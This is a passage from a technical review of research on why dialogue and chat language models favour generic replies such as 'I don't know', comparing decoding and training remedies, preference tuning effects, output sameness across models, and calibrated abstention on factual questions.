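For "I don't know.", the first form with λ = 0.5 gives −3.91 − 0.5 × (−5.30) = −1.26. The second gives 0.5 × (−3.91) + 0.5 × (−5.52) = −4.72. These are the scores for all three replies:

| Reply | Ordinary score | First form, λ = 0.5 | Second form, λ = 0.5 | First form, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I don't know. | −3.91 | −1.26 | −4.72 | 1.39 |
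| My name is Robert. | −5.30 | 0.46 | −3.00 | 6.21 |
| My name Robert is. | −11.51 | −2.41 | −5.87 | 6.68 |

"My name is Robert." ranks first when λ is between about 0.22 and 0.93. With a smaller λ, "I don't know." remains first, and with a larger one, the garbled reply ranks first because hardly anyone says it.

The model's own preference stays the same throughout. If both grammatical replies have five tokens, "I don't know." scores −0.78 per token and "My name is Robert." scores −1.06. The prompt counts as a loss for the reference at every value of λ.

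### How MMI works in practice

Li and colleagues trained their networks in the ordinary way and applied MMI only at test time, partly so they could adjust λ without retraining.

The first form produced ungrammatical replies, even with λ below 1. Applying the penalty only to the first few words reduced the problem, since early words largely determine the rest of the reply and the errors tended to come later. The method also added a reward for length.

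The second form needs a finished reply to calculate P(x | y), so it can't guide the search word by word. Instead, beam search first produced a long list of candidates, and a second network, trained to predict prompts from replies, helped rerank them. Reranking can only promote a reply already on the list.

| Method | BLEU, Twitter | Distinct-2, Twitter | BLEU, film dialogue | Distinct-2, film dialogue |
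|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary beam search | 4.31 | 10.7% | 1.28 | 1.4% |
| Subtracting the reply's probability | 4.86 | 17.5% | 1.74 | 6.6% |
| Reranking by the prompt's probability | 5.22 | 27.0% | 1.44 | 3.0% |

Reranking worked better on Twitter, and subtraction worked better on film dialogue. Li and colleagues think the candidate lists for film dialogue were so dull that they contained few better replies for reranking to select.

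The Twitter test favored MMI in two ways. The test conversations had been selected partly for interesting replies, which put dull output at a disadvantage. The judges, who compared pairs of replies to 1,000 messages, were also told to prefer the more specific reply. They favored reranking over ordinary beam search by a small but statistically significant margin.

The replies changed a great deal. When asked "How old are you?", the network trained on film dialogue now had "Twenty-eight." and "Twenty-four." at the top of its list instead of "I don't know." The third reply, "Long.", is specific but makes no sense.

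### Relevance or informativeness?

Khayrallah and Sedoc argue that reranking addresses relevance, because it measures how well the reply predicts the prompt. Relevance falls under Grice's maxim of relation, whereas "I don't know." breaks the maxim of quantity.

Replies that make the prompt easy to guess are often informative too, since a reply that fits every prompt is a poor clue to any one of them. But "You want to know my name?" makes the prompt very easy to guess and tells the listener nothing. Reranking would favor it over "Robert.", which could also answer a question about someone's brother. The objection therefore seems right in principle, although nobody appears to have counted how often reranking selects such echoes.

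Later tests of reranking gave mixed results:

- On DailyDialog, Khayrallah and Sedoc reranked 100 candidates per prompt. Distinct-2 fell from 11.6% to 10.1%, and METEOR fell from 12.8 to 12.7. They tried values of λ from 0.1 to 0.5, and the smallest did best on automatic measures of quality.
- Jiang and colleagues found that reranking raised distinct-2 from 8.6% to 12.2% on film dialogue but lowered it from 17.7% to 15.2% on Twitter. Their prompts on Twitter contained two turns by different speakers, and they suspect that a single reply was too little to predict both.
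- On Chinese social media, Wu and colleagues found a small gain, from 28.5% to 31.2%.

The method evidently depends on the candidate list and on the second network. Neither causes a problem in the hand-worked example, where the list contains a good reply and the probabilities are exact.

### What sampling leaves undone

If a model's probabilities match human conversation, random sampling produces generic replies only as often as people do. But sampling can't correct wrong probabilities. If people give an evasive answer 2% of the time and the model has learned 30%, about 30% of samples will be evasive. Developers also tend to lower the temperature or exclude improbable tokens, which shifts probability toward common phrases.

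Li and colleagues rejected sampling because they thought researchers should find a proper objective and optimise it exactly instead of adding noise to an inadequate one. Their own method only partly meets that standard, since it changes the decoding objective but not the training objective.

In *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) make a similar criticism of sampling and modified beam search. They argue that the model's token probabilities are poor and that a different decoder doesn't improve them.

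### Searching among acceptable replies only

Yoshida and colleagues defend searching for the most probable output, provided the search excludes the bad ones. They look for the most probable output that has some attribute *a*, such as a certain length or a certain quality. By Bayes' theorem:

log P(y | x, a) = log P(y | x) + log P(a | x, y) − log P(a | x)

The last term is again the same for every reply, so the decoder can rank replies by the ordinary score plus the log-probability that the reply has the attribute. During beam search, a classifier estimates that probability from the part of the reply written so far. For example, if the classifier estimates a 5% chance that "I don't" will become an informative reply, the decoder adds −3.0 to the score. A 90% chance for "My name" adds only −0.1.

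The classifier that guided LLaMA-7B was trained on responses to 14,000 instructions, which a separate scoring model had labeled good or bad. Even when ordinary beam search returned some text, the scoring model rated the guided response higher in 59.9% of cases and the ordinary one higher in 19%, so guidance did more than prevent empty output. The human raters' preference for guided responses is better evidence, because the classifier was trained on that same scoring model's labels.

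Nobody seems to have built such a classifier for evasive replies in dialogue. It should work at least as well as MMI at keeping "I don't know." out of the output, because it could detect evasion directly instead of inferring it from how common a reply is. It would also suppress honest admissions of ignorance unless it could distinguish them from evasion.

Adding a classifier would not change the model's RUQ score. One could score the model and classifier together, but if the classifier excluded "I don't know." completely, the result would be close to 100% by construction, and we would learn nothing about the model from it.

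### A ranking loss

Wu and colleagues changed the training objective so that the model also learns to rank the reference above other replies. For each prompt *x* and reference *y*, they drew a reply *y⁻* at random from the whole training set and used this loss:

loss = −log P(y | x) + λ × max{ 0, log P(y⁻ | x) − log P(y | x) + γ }

The first term is the ordinary likelihood loss. The second is a penalty that applies unless the reference beats the random reply by at least γ. Training used λ = 0.1 and γ = 0.18, with four random replies drawn for each pair.

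In the invented vacation example, the reference reply, "We went to Rome.", has a total log-probability of −7.0, and "I don't know." has −3.5. If "I don't know." is the random reply, the penalty is 0.1 × (−3.5 + 7.0 + 0.18), or about 0.37. If training raises the reference to −3.0 while "I don't know." stays at −3.5, the reference is ahead by 0.5, which is more than 0.18, so the penalty is zero.

The penalty probably falls mostly on generic replies, even though random replies are rarely "I don't know." A random informative reply, such as a remark about a bank, is usually much less probable than the reference after a question about vacations, so it incurs no penalty. Replies that suit any prompt are likely to be penalized because their probability comes too close to the reference's.

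#### The gradient

The gradient shows how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, and training moves the weights in the opposite direction. For this loss there are two cases:

- If the reference leads by more than γ, the penalty is zero and the gradient is the ordinary one, −∇log P(y | x).
- If it leads by less than γ, or trails, the gradient is −(1 + λ)∇log P(y | x) + λ∇log P(y⁻ | x). A training step then raises the reference more strongly than usual and lowers the random reply.

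Wu and colleagues print these swapped, so the extra push applies when the reference is already well ahead. Training on the printed version would give no extra push on prompts where "I don't know." outranks the reference, which are the ones that need it. The error probably didn't affect their results, because they used Theano, which can compute gradients from the loss automatically.

#### Results

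Three annotators rated ten replies to each of 100 prompts as unusable, usable but possibly generic, or relevant and informative.

| Method | Unusable | Usable | Informative | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 52.5% | 20.5% | 27.0% | 28.5% |
| Ordinary training with MMI | 51.9% | 19.9% | 28.2% | 31.2% |
| Ranking loss | 48.2% | 15.4% | 36.4% | 35.8% |
| Ranking loss with MMI | 47.4% | 18.8% | 33.9% | 34.5% |

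The ranking loss raised the share of informative replies by 9.4 percentage points, and MMI raised it by 1.2 points. Adding MMI to the ranking loss lowered the share by 2.6 points. The ranking loss also reduced overlap with the reference replies. Wu and colleagues attribute this partly to the number of references that are themselves generic.

Part of the gain may have arisen because the ordinary network had not finished learning. Perplexity fell from 110 to 85.6 with the ranking loss, although adding a penalty to the likelihood loss would normally make a fully trained model slightly worse at predicting text. Both networks made seven passes through the data, and the one with the ranking loss learned faster, so longer training might have closed some of the gap.

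Of all the remedies here, this loss comes closest to training a model for the RUQ test, since both compare the reference with another reply to the same prompt. It should therefore raise the RUQ score, at least on training prompts. The main difference is that the loss as written compares scores for whole replies, while RUQ compares per-token scores. Wu and colleagues published their paper before RUQ existed and offer only examples in which generic replies move down the candidate list.

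### Giving common tokens less weight

Jiang and colleagues blamed dull replies on the large share of the training loss that comes from common tokens. Their remedy, frequency-aware cross-entropy, multiplies each token's loss by a weight. In the version they preferred, the weight depends on how often the token appears in the model's own output:

weight = 1 − (token's frequency / frequency of the most common token)

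If "i" is the most common token, at 10% of the output, its loss weight is 0, and the network learns nothing from the places where "i" is the correct token. A token at 5% has a weight of 0.5, and one at 0.1% has 0.99. The weights are then rescaled to average 1.

They applied this loss briefly to networks that had already trained in the ordinary way. For a fair comparison, they gave another copy of each network the same extra training with the ordinary loss:

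| Training | Distinct-2, film dialogue | BLEU, film dialogue | Distinct-2, Twitter | BLEU, Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.6% | 7.3 | 17.7% | 8.8 |
| Ordinary, with extra training | 14.2% | 7.6 | 17.5% | 8.8 |
| Frequency-aware | 20.5% | 8.0 | 24.2% | 8.3 |

Extra training alone accounts for nearly half of the gain in variety on film dialogue and none of it on Twitter. On Twitter, people preferred the frequency-aware network's replies to the ordinary network's by 38.6% to 21.5%. When someone asked about the television series *Criminal Minds*, the ordinary network produced "i do n't know what to say", while the frequency-aware one produced a reply that it was watching the show now.

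The weighted loss changes the model's probabilities, and with enough training it would make them wrong by design. Suppose people begin 14% of replies with "I", and "I" has a weight of 0.2 while every other token has a weight of 1. The loss is then lowest when the model gives "I" a probability of 0.028 / (0.028 + 0.86), or about 3%.

"I don't know." consists almost entirely of common tokens, so its score should fall. But most references also contain tokens like "I" and the period, and their scores would fall too. The RUQ score would probably rise, because informative replies usually include at least one rarer word whose score would rise. Short references such as "I'm fine." might gain nothing.

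### Unlikelihood training

Likelihood training raises the probability of the correct token and lowers all the others only as a side effect. Unlikelihood training, which Welleck and colleagues introduced, also picks out particular tokens to push down. If *C* is the set of unwanted tokens at some position, the loss there is:

loss = −log P(correct token) − α × Σ log(1 − P(c)), summed over each token *c* in *C*

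The number α sets the strength of the penalty. An unwanted token with a probability of 0.1 adds about 0.11 to the sum, and one with a probability of 0.9 adds 2.30, so the penalty is heaviest for the unwanted tokens to which the model gives the highest probability.

In the basic version, the unwanted tokens are those already in the text, except the correct next token. A second version has the model generate a continuation and then penalises every token in a repeated phrase.

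Welleck and colleagues tested both together on Wikipedia articles. With beam search, the share of four-word sequences that repeated earlier ones fell from 52.3% to 1.3%, compared with 0.6% in human text. Crowdworkers preferred the new model's text to the ordinary model's in 82% of comparisons. Perplexity rose slightly, from 25.6 to 26.7.

This is strong evidence about loops but little evidence about "I don't know." If the basic version counted the prompt as earlier text, it would penalise "I" and "know" after "Do you know where I parked?" but neither word after "What color is grass?"

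#### Penalising overused words

Li, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, adapted the method to conversation. One of their versions compares how often each token appears in the model's replies and in human ones. It penalises a token only if the model overuses it, with this weight:

weight = (model's frequency) × log (model's frequency / human frequency)

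If a token makes up 5% of the model's output and 1% of human replies, the weight is 0.05 × ln 5, or about 0.08. The weight is zero if the two frequencies match.

The new model started from a network trained on about 2.2 billion Reddit comments. In tests on conversations between people with assigned personalities, the share of common tokens in its output fell by nine percentage points to match the human rate, while perplexity rose slightly. In an evaluation based on 252 conversations, people significantly preferred the new model when asked which one they would rather talk to at length.

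This correction would continue even after the model is accurate, because the frequencies come from the model's chosen output, not from its probabilities. By the counting argument, even a perfect model would overuse common words when the decoder searches for the most probable reply. To remove that excess, training would have to push the probabilities of common words below the human rate.

#### Penalising whole replies

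A more direct approach penalises the stock reply itself. *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation* (He and Glass, 2019) measured the share of a model's output taken up by its single most frequent reply. In the paper's ordinary models, a reply such as "I don't know" made up around 30% of the output.

Their method monitors the model's replies during further training. When one reply exceeds a chosen share of recent output, such as 1%, the procedure does two things:

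1. It lowers the log-probability of that reply to the current prompt.
2. It raises the log-probability of the reference for the same prompt, with a smaller weight, so that the model keeps its general ability.

He and Glass report that the most frequent reply became much rarer and the output became more varied. Both steps move the RUQ comparison in the right direction, so the method should raise the score on any prompt where the model had answered "I don't know."

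Negative training that penalizes frequent replies could also teach the model to rotate among evasions. A model with 200 ways of not answering, each making up 0.5% of its output, would never trigger the penalty. Li, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Diversifying Neural Dialogue Generation via Negative Distillation*, raise this objection and add that negative training can introduce rare but meaningless replies. They first train a "negative teacher" to give a generic reply to each prompt, then train the dialogue model to differ from it as much as possible. They report better results than earlier forms of negative training.

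### Training on paraphrases

The remaining method, simulated multiple reference training, uses a paraphrasing program to reword each reference reply and doesn't penalise anything. In Khayrallah and Sedoc's example, the prompt is about wanting to learn a lot, and the reply is "You are going to take courses?" The paraphraser produces a different wording of that reply on each pass through the data.

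The chatbot learns from the paraphraser's probabilities as well as from the words it picked. At each position the loss is:

loss = −Σ P_paraphraser(v) × log P_chatbot(v), summed over every token *v* in the vocabulary

If the paraphraser gives "take" a probability of 0.6 and "attend" 0.3, the chatbot learns to give both words some probability, whereas ordinary training rewards only the word in the reference reply.

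On DailyDialog, METEOR rose from 12.8 to 13.8 and distinct-2 from 11.6% to 17.4%. People preferred the new model's replies to the default model's. To the person trying to eat only fruit, vegetables and chicken, the new model replied "What kind of fruit do you prefer?" instead of "I don't know what to eat." In human comparisons, it did about as well as a model first trained on some 200 million lines of film dialogue.

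The effect of paraphrasing on the RUQ score is hard to predict. Paraphrasing divides the probability of an informative reply among several wordings, which could lower the score of the exact reference. But it also divides the probability of evasive replies, because when the reference is "I don't know.", the chatbot also learns "I have no idea." and similar phrases. Evasion then takes more forms, which weakens the advantage a generic reply has under the counting argument. Paraphrases can't supply replies with a different meaning, so most of the one-to-many problem remains.

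Khayrallah and Sedoc introduced RUQ soon afterward and used the same data and default settings, so they could easily have settled this, but they published scores only for filtering and tuning.

### Should developers fix the model or the search?

Khayrallah and Sedoc argue that developers should correct the preference before decoding, in either the data or the model. Wu and colleagues likewise conclude that the problem comes from learning, because their ranking loss helped more than MMI did. Welleck and colleagues blame the likelihood objective, because changing it reduced repetition.

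These experiments show that training can help, but they are weaker evidence about the cause. A penalty on an unwanted output makes it rarer whether the model had given it too much probability or the right amount. Wu and colleagues' comparison also depends on how well each method was set up. Their beam held ten candidates, compared with Li and colleagues' 200, so MMI may have had little to choose from.

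Yoshida and colleagues consider a perfectly trained model whose most probable output is still bad. More or better likelihood training can't help such a model. Changing the objective could, but the model's probabilities would then no longer match what people say. They therefore favor leaving the model unchanged and excluding bad outputs during the search. They accept that the training of current models still has room to improve.

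Whether the model itself needs to change depends on the prompt. For an open-ended prompt like "What did you do today?", even a good model may rank "I don't know" first. Excluding that reply lets the decoder pick a sensible one, so the model doesn't need fixing.

The network in the earlier example has learned only that the answer to "What color is grass?" is one of ten colors. It gives each color a probability of 9% and "I don't know." 10%. Excluding "I don't know." raises each color to 10%, so the decoder now names a color, but it has only one chance in ten of naming green. The network gave the evasive answer because it had not learned which color grass is, and no decoder can supply that information.

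Conditioning at decoding is enough when the model has learned which replies fit but ranks a generic one above them. If the model makes too little use of the prompt, developers have to change the training.

The table lists each remedy with its main evidence. RUQ scores exist only for the last two.

| Remedy | Where it acts | Main evidence | Has anyone measured its effect on the preference? |
|---|---|---|---|
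| Random sampling | Decoding | Generic replies were common with beam search but not in samples from the same networks | It can't have one |
| MMI | Decoding | Distinct-2 on Twitter rose from 10.7% to 27.0%, but later results were mixed | It can't have one |
| Search guided by a classifier | Decoding | People preferred guided responses from LLaMA-7B, 55.0% to 30.5% | It can't have one |
| Ranking loss | Training objective | Informative replies rose from 27.0% to 36.4% | No |
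| Frequency-aware loss | Training objective | People preferred its replies, 38.6% to 21.5% | No |
| Unlikelihood training | Training objective | Repetition nearly disappeared on Wikipedia text, and common words fell to the human rate in dialogue | No |
| Negative training | Further training on the model's own replies | The most frequent reply became much rarer | No |
| Simulated multiple references | Training targets | People preferred its replies, 43.5% to 35.8% | No |
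| Entropy filtering | Training data | RUQ rose from 28.5% to 37.9% on training prompts and from 12.2% to 15.5% on test prompts | Yes |
| Hyperparameter tuning | Training settings | RUQ rose from 28.5% to 95.3% on training prompts and from 12.2% to 35.7% on test prompts | Yes |

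## Do instruction-tuned chat models still prefer generic replies?

Recent studies of chat models examine how the models rank pairs of replies, how similar their answers are to one another, and when they admit ignorance. None compares the probability of a stock phrase with that of a human reply to the same prompt, so they provide no figure comparable to the 2021 RUQ scores. Most of their evidence concerns the models' output, and a common complaint about that output is now that it gives specific answers without a good basis, rather than generic ones.

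### What changed in training

Khayrallah and Sedoc trained their models only on DailyDialog, whereas chat models are trained in stages. Developers first train a much larger network to predict the next token in a vast collection of text. They then train it on written answers to instructions, and finally on choices that people or other models made between pairs of replies.

Developers commonly use those choices in one of two ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second network learns to predict which reply people would choose, and the chat model is trained to produce replies that this network scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the second network and trains the chat model directly on the pairs of replies. Both methods discourage the model from changing too much from its starting point, and a number called β sets how strongly.

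The first two stages still use likelihood training, so the counting argument applies to them. But people who write example answers for training seldom write "I don't know" when they can answer the question. If the share of evasive answers falls from 0.45% to 0.001%, the evasive answer becomes the most probable only when there are about 100,000 equally likely informative replies, instead of 222. Open-ended requests with long answers can easily have that many. Some preference for empty or stock output remained after fine-tuning in Alpaca and Guanaco, the two tuned versions of LLaMA-7B that Yoshida and colleagues searched for exact modes.

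Preference tuning changes the argument more, because the model no longer has to match how often people say something. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, give a formula for what perfect RLHF or DPO would do to two replies, A and B:

P(A) / P(B) after tuning = [P(A) / P(B) before tuning] × [a / (1 − a)]^(1/β)

Here *a* is the share of people who prefer A. Suppose "I don't know" starts out 4.5 times as probable as an informative reply, but 90% of people prefer the informative one. With β = 1, the second factor is 9, so the informative reply ends up twice as probable. With β = 0.1, the factor is 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion. Perfect tuning could reverse almost any preference for an evasive reply if raters clearly dislike that reply.

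### How tuned models rank preferred replies

Real models fall far short of this ideal. Chen and colleagues measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which a model gives the preferred reply at least as high a probability as the rejected one. They tested four models of about seven billion weights on pairs from AlpacaFarm, a collection of preference data. The "ideal" columns give the median accuracy that perfect tuning would achieve across a range of β values.

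| Model | Per-token score | Ideal | Whole-reply probability | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 54% | 98% | 42% | 99% |
| Tulu 2 7B DPO | 53% | 97% | 42% | 99% |
| Gemma 7B IT | 54% | 73% | 40% | 93% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 53% | 97% | 40% | 99% |

The whole-reply results are below the 50% expected by chance, probably because people tend to prefer longer replies. Chen and colleagues warn that the per-token results may mean little in practice, since nobody knows how to sample from such scores.

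They also trained three older models with DPO and tracked how each model ranked the two replies in individual training pairs. In a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the wrong rankings by the time the validation loss reached its lowest point. It mostly widened the margin in pairs that the model already ranked correctly.

The loss function explains why. For each pair, the DPO loss starts at 0.69 and falls as the preferred reply becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. If the rejected reply's total log-probability starts out higher by *c*, the ranking reverses only when the loss falls below log(1 + e^(−βc)). With β = 0.1, that threshold is 0.53 for a difference of 3.5 and 0.03 for a difference of 35, which is quite possible between two long replies. Training usually stops well before the loss gets as low as 0.03.

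Early in training, ranking accuracy rose along with the share of the model's replies that a GPT-4 judge preferred. Later, ranking accuracy kept rising while that share fell.

Ranking accuracy resembles RUQ in form, but the rejected reply in a preference pair is rarely generic. Often both replies are full attempts at an answer, and the worse one may be wrong, rude or less well organized. A model could rank the replies in such pairs no better than chance and still rank both far above "I don't know."

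Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, use a third comparison to test which facts a model can recognize. They check whether the correct answer has a higher per-token score than each of 20 alternatives of the same kind, such as other authors' names when the answer is an author.

| Measure | Reply that should win | Reply it has to beat |
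|---|---|---|
| RUQ | The human reference | "I don't know." |
| Ranking accuracy | The reply that raters preferred | The reply that raters rejected |
| Ellinger and Groh's recognition test | The correct answer | 20 alternatives of the same kind |

An evaluator with access to a chat model's probabilities could add "I don't know." to the alternatives in the last test and get something very close to a RUQ score. Factual questions have few valid answers, so the result would be easier to interpret than one from small talk.

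### When the preferred reply becomes less probable

DPO trains a model only to make the preferred reply more probable relative to the rejected one, so it can succeed while making both less probable. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls a fall in the probability of preferred replies "likelihood displacement". *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the probabilities of preferred and rejected replies both fell sharply after DPO, on test data as well as training data.

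The lost probability has to go to other replies, and these may be worse. Razin and colleagues showed this with single prompts and one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, and much of the lost probability went to "Yes". According to their analysis, if the network represents "No" and "Never" similarly, pushing "Never" down also pushes "No" down, and an answer that differs from both can gain.

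Refusals are stock replies of chat models, and training meant to encourage them can make them less frequent. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of its own replies. In more than 70% of the pairs, both replies were refusals. The model's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Training on only the 5% of pairs whose replies had the most different internal representations prevented the drop.

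This matters for RUQ because "I don't know." may be the reply that gains. In the following invented example, all three replies answer "Where did you go on vacation?" and have five tokens, so total and per-token scores rank them in the same order:

| Reply | Role in training | Total log-probability before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| We went to Rome. | Preferred | −7.0 | −9.0 |
| We visited my aunt. | Rejected | −6.0 | −14.0 |
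| I don't know. | Not in the pair | −8.0 | −8.0 |

Training corrected the ranking of the pair, so ranking accuracy improved. But "I don't know." now scores above the preferred reply, so the RUQ comparison got worse. The example shows only that this can happen. Razin and colleagues did not test evasive replies, and the refusals they did test lost probability.

### Why tuned models repeat familiar answers

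If preference tuning reduces evasion, it may also reduce variety. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that raters favor text that feels familiar. Across 6,874 pairs of replies that people had rated as equally correct, they found that helpfulness ratings rose with a reply's per-token score under a model without preference tuning. The weight α on that score was 0.57 using one large model's probabilities and 0.65 using another's, both clearly above zero.

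The replies in each pair were matched only on correctness, so the more typical ones may also have been clearer or more complete. The weight may therefore overstate the preference for familiarity itself.

Zhang and colleagues then calculate what such a bias would do to a perfectly tuned model:

P(reply) after tuning ∝ P(reply) before tuning^γ × exp(true quality / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". For any positive α, γ is greater than 1, so the model exaggerates the probability differences it started with.

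Suppose a model initially gives one familiar answer a probability of 0.45% and divides the rest equally among 1,000 others of the same quality. Random sampling returns the familiar answer about once in 222 tries. Its probability rises to 2% with γ = 2 and to 65% with γ = 5, at which point sampling no longer reliably avoids a bad mode.

"I don't know" would gain this much only if raters considered it as good as an informative answer. The real value of γ is also uncertain, because Zhang and colleagues estimated α from per-token scores, but their formula uses the probability of the whole reply.

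One remedy is to ask the model for several answers, such as five jokes about coffee, and a probability for each. In creative writing, this made the output 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as when the model was asked for one answer at a time. The tuned models could evidently still produce other answers.

### Do different models give the same answers?

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests. They converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured how similar the lists were, with 1 as the maximum. Answers from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases, even with random sampling. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, most compared it to a river.

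In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reexamined these results. Answers to the same request will always be somewhat similar, so they compared pairs of answers that express different ideas, such as one that describes time as a river and one that describes it as a thief.

| Pairs of answers | Share with a similarity above 0.8 |
|---|---|
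| Different requests | About 0.05% |
| Same request, different ideas | 20% to 32% |
| Same request, as reported by Jiang and colleagues | 61.2% |

The sameness is real, since the last figure is two to three times the one above it, but much smaller than a comparison with unrelated answers suggests. Schaeffer and colleagues also repeated the request about time with 15 newer models, and 80.5% of the answers used the river. Time was one of the least varied of their 12 topics.

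Neither team knows how varied human answers would be. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a model that matched human habits might also do so often. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers but suspected that language models had written most of them.

Other results are also mixed. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which training on written answers preserved variety and DPO reduced it. After tuning, the answers to 40% to 79% of the questions in the TruthfulQA test all meant the same thing for a given question. That is weak evidence of a fault, because its questions are about common misconceptions, and a good model should often give the same correct answer each time. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that output can also be more varied than the target data, depending on the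 model and the data set.

### Sameness is different from saying little

The dialogue models of 2015 gave the same reply to different prompts, whereas the studies of sameness measure whether a model repeats its reply to a single prompt. "Time is a river" is a familiar metaphor, but it answers a request for a metaphor about time and would make no sense as a reply to "How old are you?"

The first row of the table above gives some evidence that chat models no longer favor generic replies. If they had answered most of these requests with one stock phrase, answers to different requests would have been nearly identical, but their median similarity was only about 0.11. This result covers only the models' output on open-ended requests, so it doesn't show how they would rank "I don't know."

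Current models do reuse wording across prompts. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models*, review complaints about routine praise, canned reassurance and repeated offers of further help. Such phrases are as generic as "I don't know", but they usually surround an answer instead of replacing it. Counting them would therefore be a poor measure of how informative the answer is. Wu and colleagues also found few comparable measurements for the newest releases.

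A reply can also sound specific but contain mostly general information. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked 12 models to predict their own behavior on test questions. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.24 with what the models did. When they asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead, the correlation was 0.28, so the models' answers about themselves contained little that was specific to each model.

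### When "I don't know" is the better answer

On factual questions, the main worry about chat models is that they say "I don't know" too rarely. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

The counting argument shows how a model can rank "I don't know." first and still invent dates. Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday. It gives "I don't know." a probability of 0.45% and divides the rest evenly among 365 dates, or about 0.27% each. That reply is the most probable one, so the model would look evasive under beam search. Under random sampling it would look overconfident, because more than 99% of samples would name a date and nearly all of those dates would be wrong.

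Kalai and colleagues trace part of the problem to pretraining. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. They estimate that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

Later training could teach the model to abstain, but most tests discourage this by giving one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know." Even a guess with a 1-in-365 chance of being right then has a higher expected score than abstaining. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely used tests that give no credit for expressing uncertainty, including MMLU-Pro, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. It adds that human raters often prefer confident answers, so preference tuning can also discourage abstaining.

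A model that lacks the exact date has to give a less specific answer or risk being wrong. Grice illustrated the same clash between quantity and quality with a speaker who could say only "Somewhere in the South of France".

### Less specific answers

A speaker in that position can still say something useful. Kalai and colleagues contrast "September 30" with "Sometime in autumn", which is less informative but more likely to be true.

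Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, apply this idea to long answers. Their method has four steps:

1. The model writes an answer and splits it into separate claims.
2. It states how confident it is in each claim.
3. For each doubtful claim, it writes a series of vaguer versions and keeps the most specific one that passes a confidence threshold.
4. It combines the results into a new answer.

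On two tests with five models, replacing doubtful claims with less specific ones, such as a year instead of a full date of birth, balanced accuracy and retained information better than deleting the claims did.

Ellinger and Groh instead train the model to choose the level of detail itself. They sample 20 answers to a question and find the most specific value that at least 16 of them share. If the sampled dates differ but at least 16 fall in 1879, the model learns to answer "1879". If no such value exists, it learns to say "I don't know."

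They score the results with a measure that rewards detail and punishes errors. A wrong answer scores −1, "I don't know." scores 0, and a correct answer scores up to 1 depending on how much it narrows down the possibilities. By their formula, a correct day scores 1, a correct year about 0.54 and a correct century about 0.18. The chances in this example about Albert Einstein's birth are invented:

| Answer | Chance of being right | Expected score if only the exact date counts | Expected score by Ellinger and Groh's measure |
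|---|---|---|---|
| March 14, 1879 | 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 |
| 1879 | 95% | 0 | 0.46 |
| The 19th century | 99% | 0 | 0.17 |
| I don't know. | – | 0 | 0 |

The first scoring rule rewards the guess, and the second rewards the year. On questions about when well-known people were born and died, training had these effects, with scores multiplied by 100:

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Score before | Score after | Score with one fixed level of detail |
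|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B | 13.8% | 56.0% | −73.5 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 38.4% | 69.5% | −23.8 | 29.6 | 15.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 61.0% | 70.1% | 20.0 | 37.5 | 29.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 50.0% | 62.6% | −2.6 | 15.5 | 29.9 |

The last column gives the result of shortening the untrained model's more detailed dates to a year, or to a century for LFM. Ellinger and Groh chose these levels after seeing which scored best. Training clearly beat shortening for Ministral and Qwen, but shortening worked much better for Gemma, the largest model. Results for places were more mixed.

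On new kinds of questions, all four models became vaguer more often when their original answer had a low per-token score. This suggests that they learned to adjust detail to confidence rather than becoming vague everywhere. But a model's samples can agree and still be wrong, since the model can repeat the same mistake 20 times.

Ellinger and Groh also compared each model with a program that always gives a generic answer, such as "an author" when asked who wrote a book. Their comparison ranks any correct answer above "I don't know", and "I don't know" above any wrong answer. If both answers are correct, the more specific one wins. The generic answers won more often than they lost against all four models, before and after training, because answers like "an author" are hardly ever wrong.
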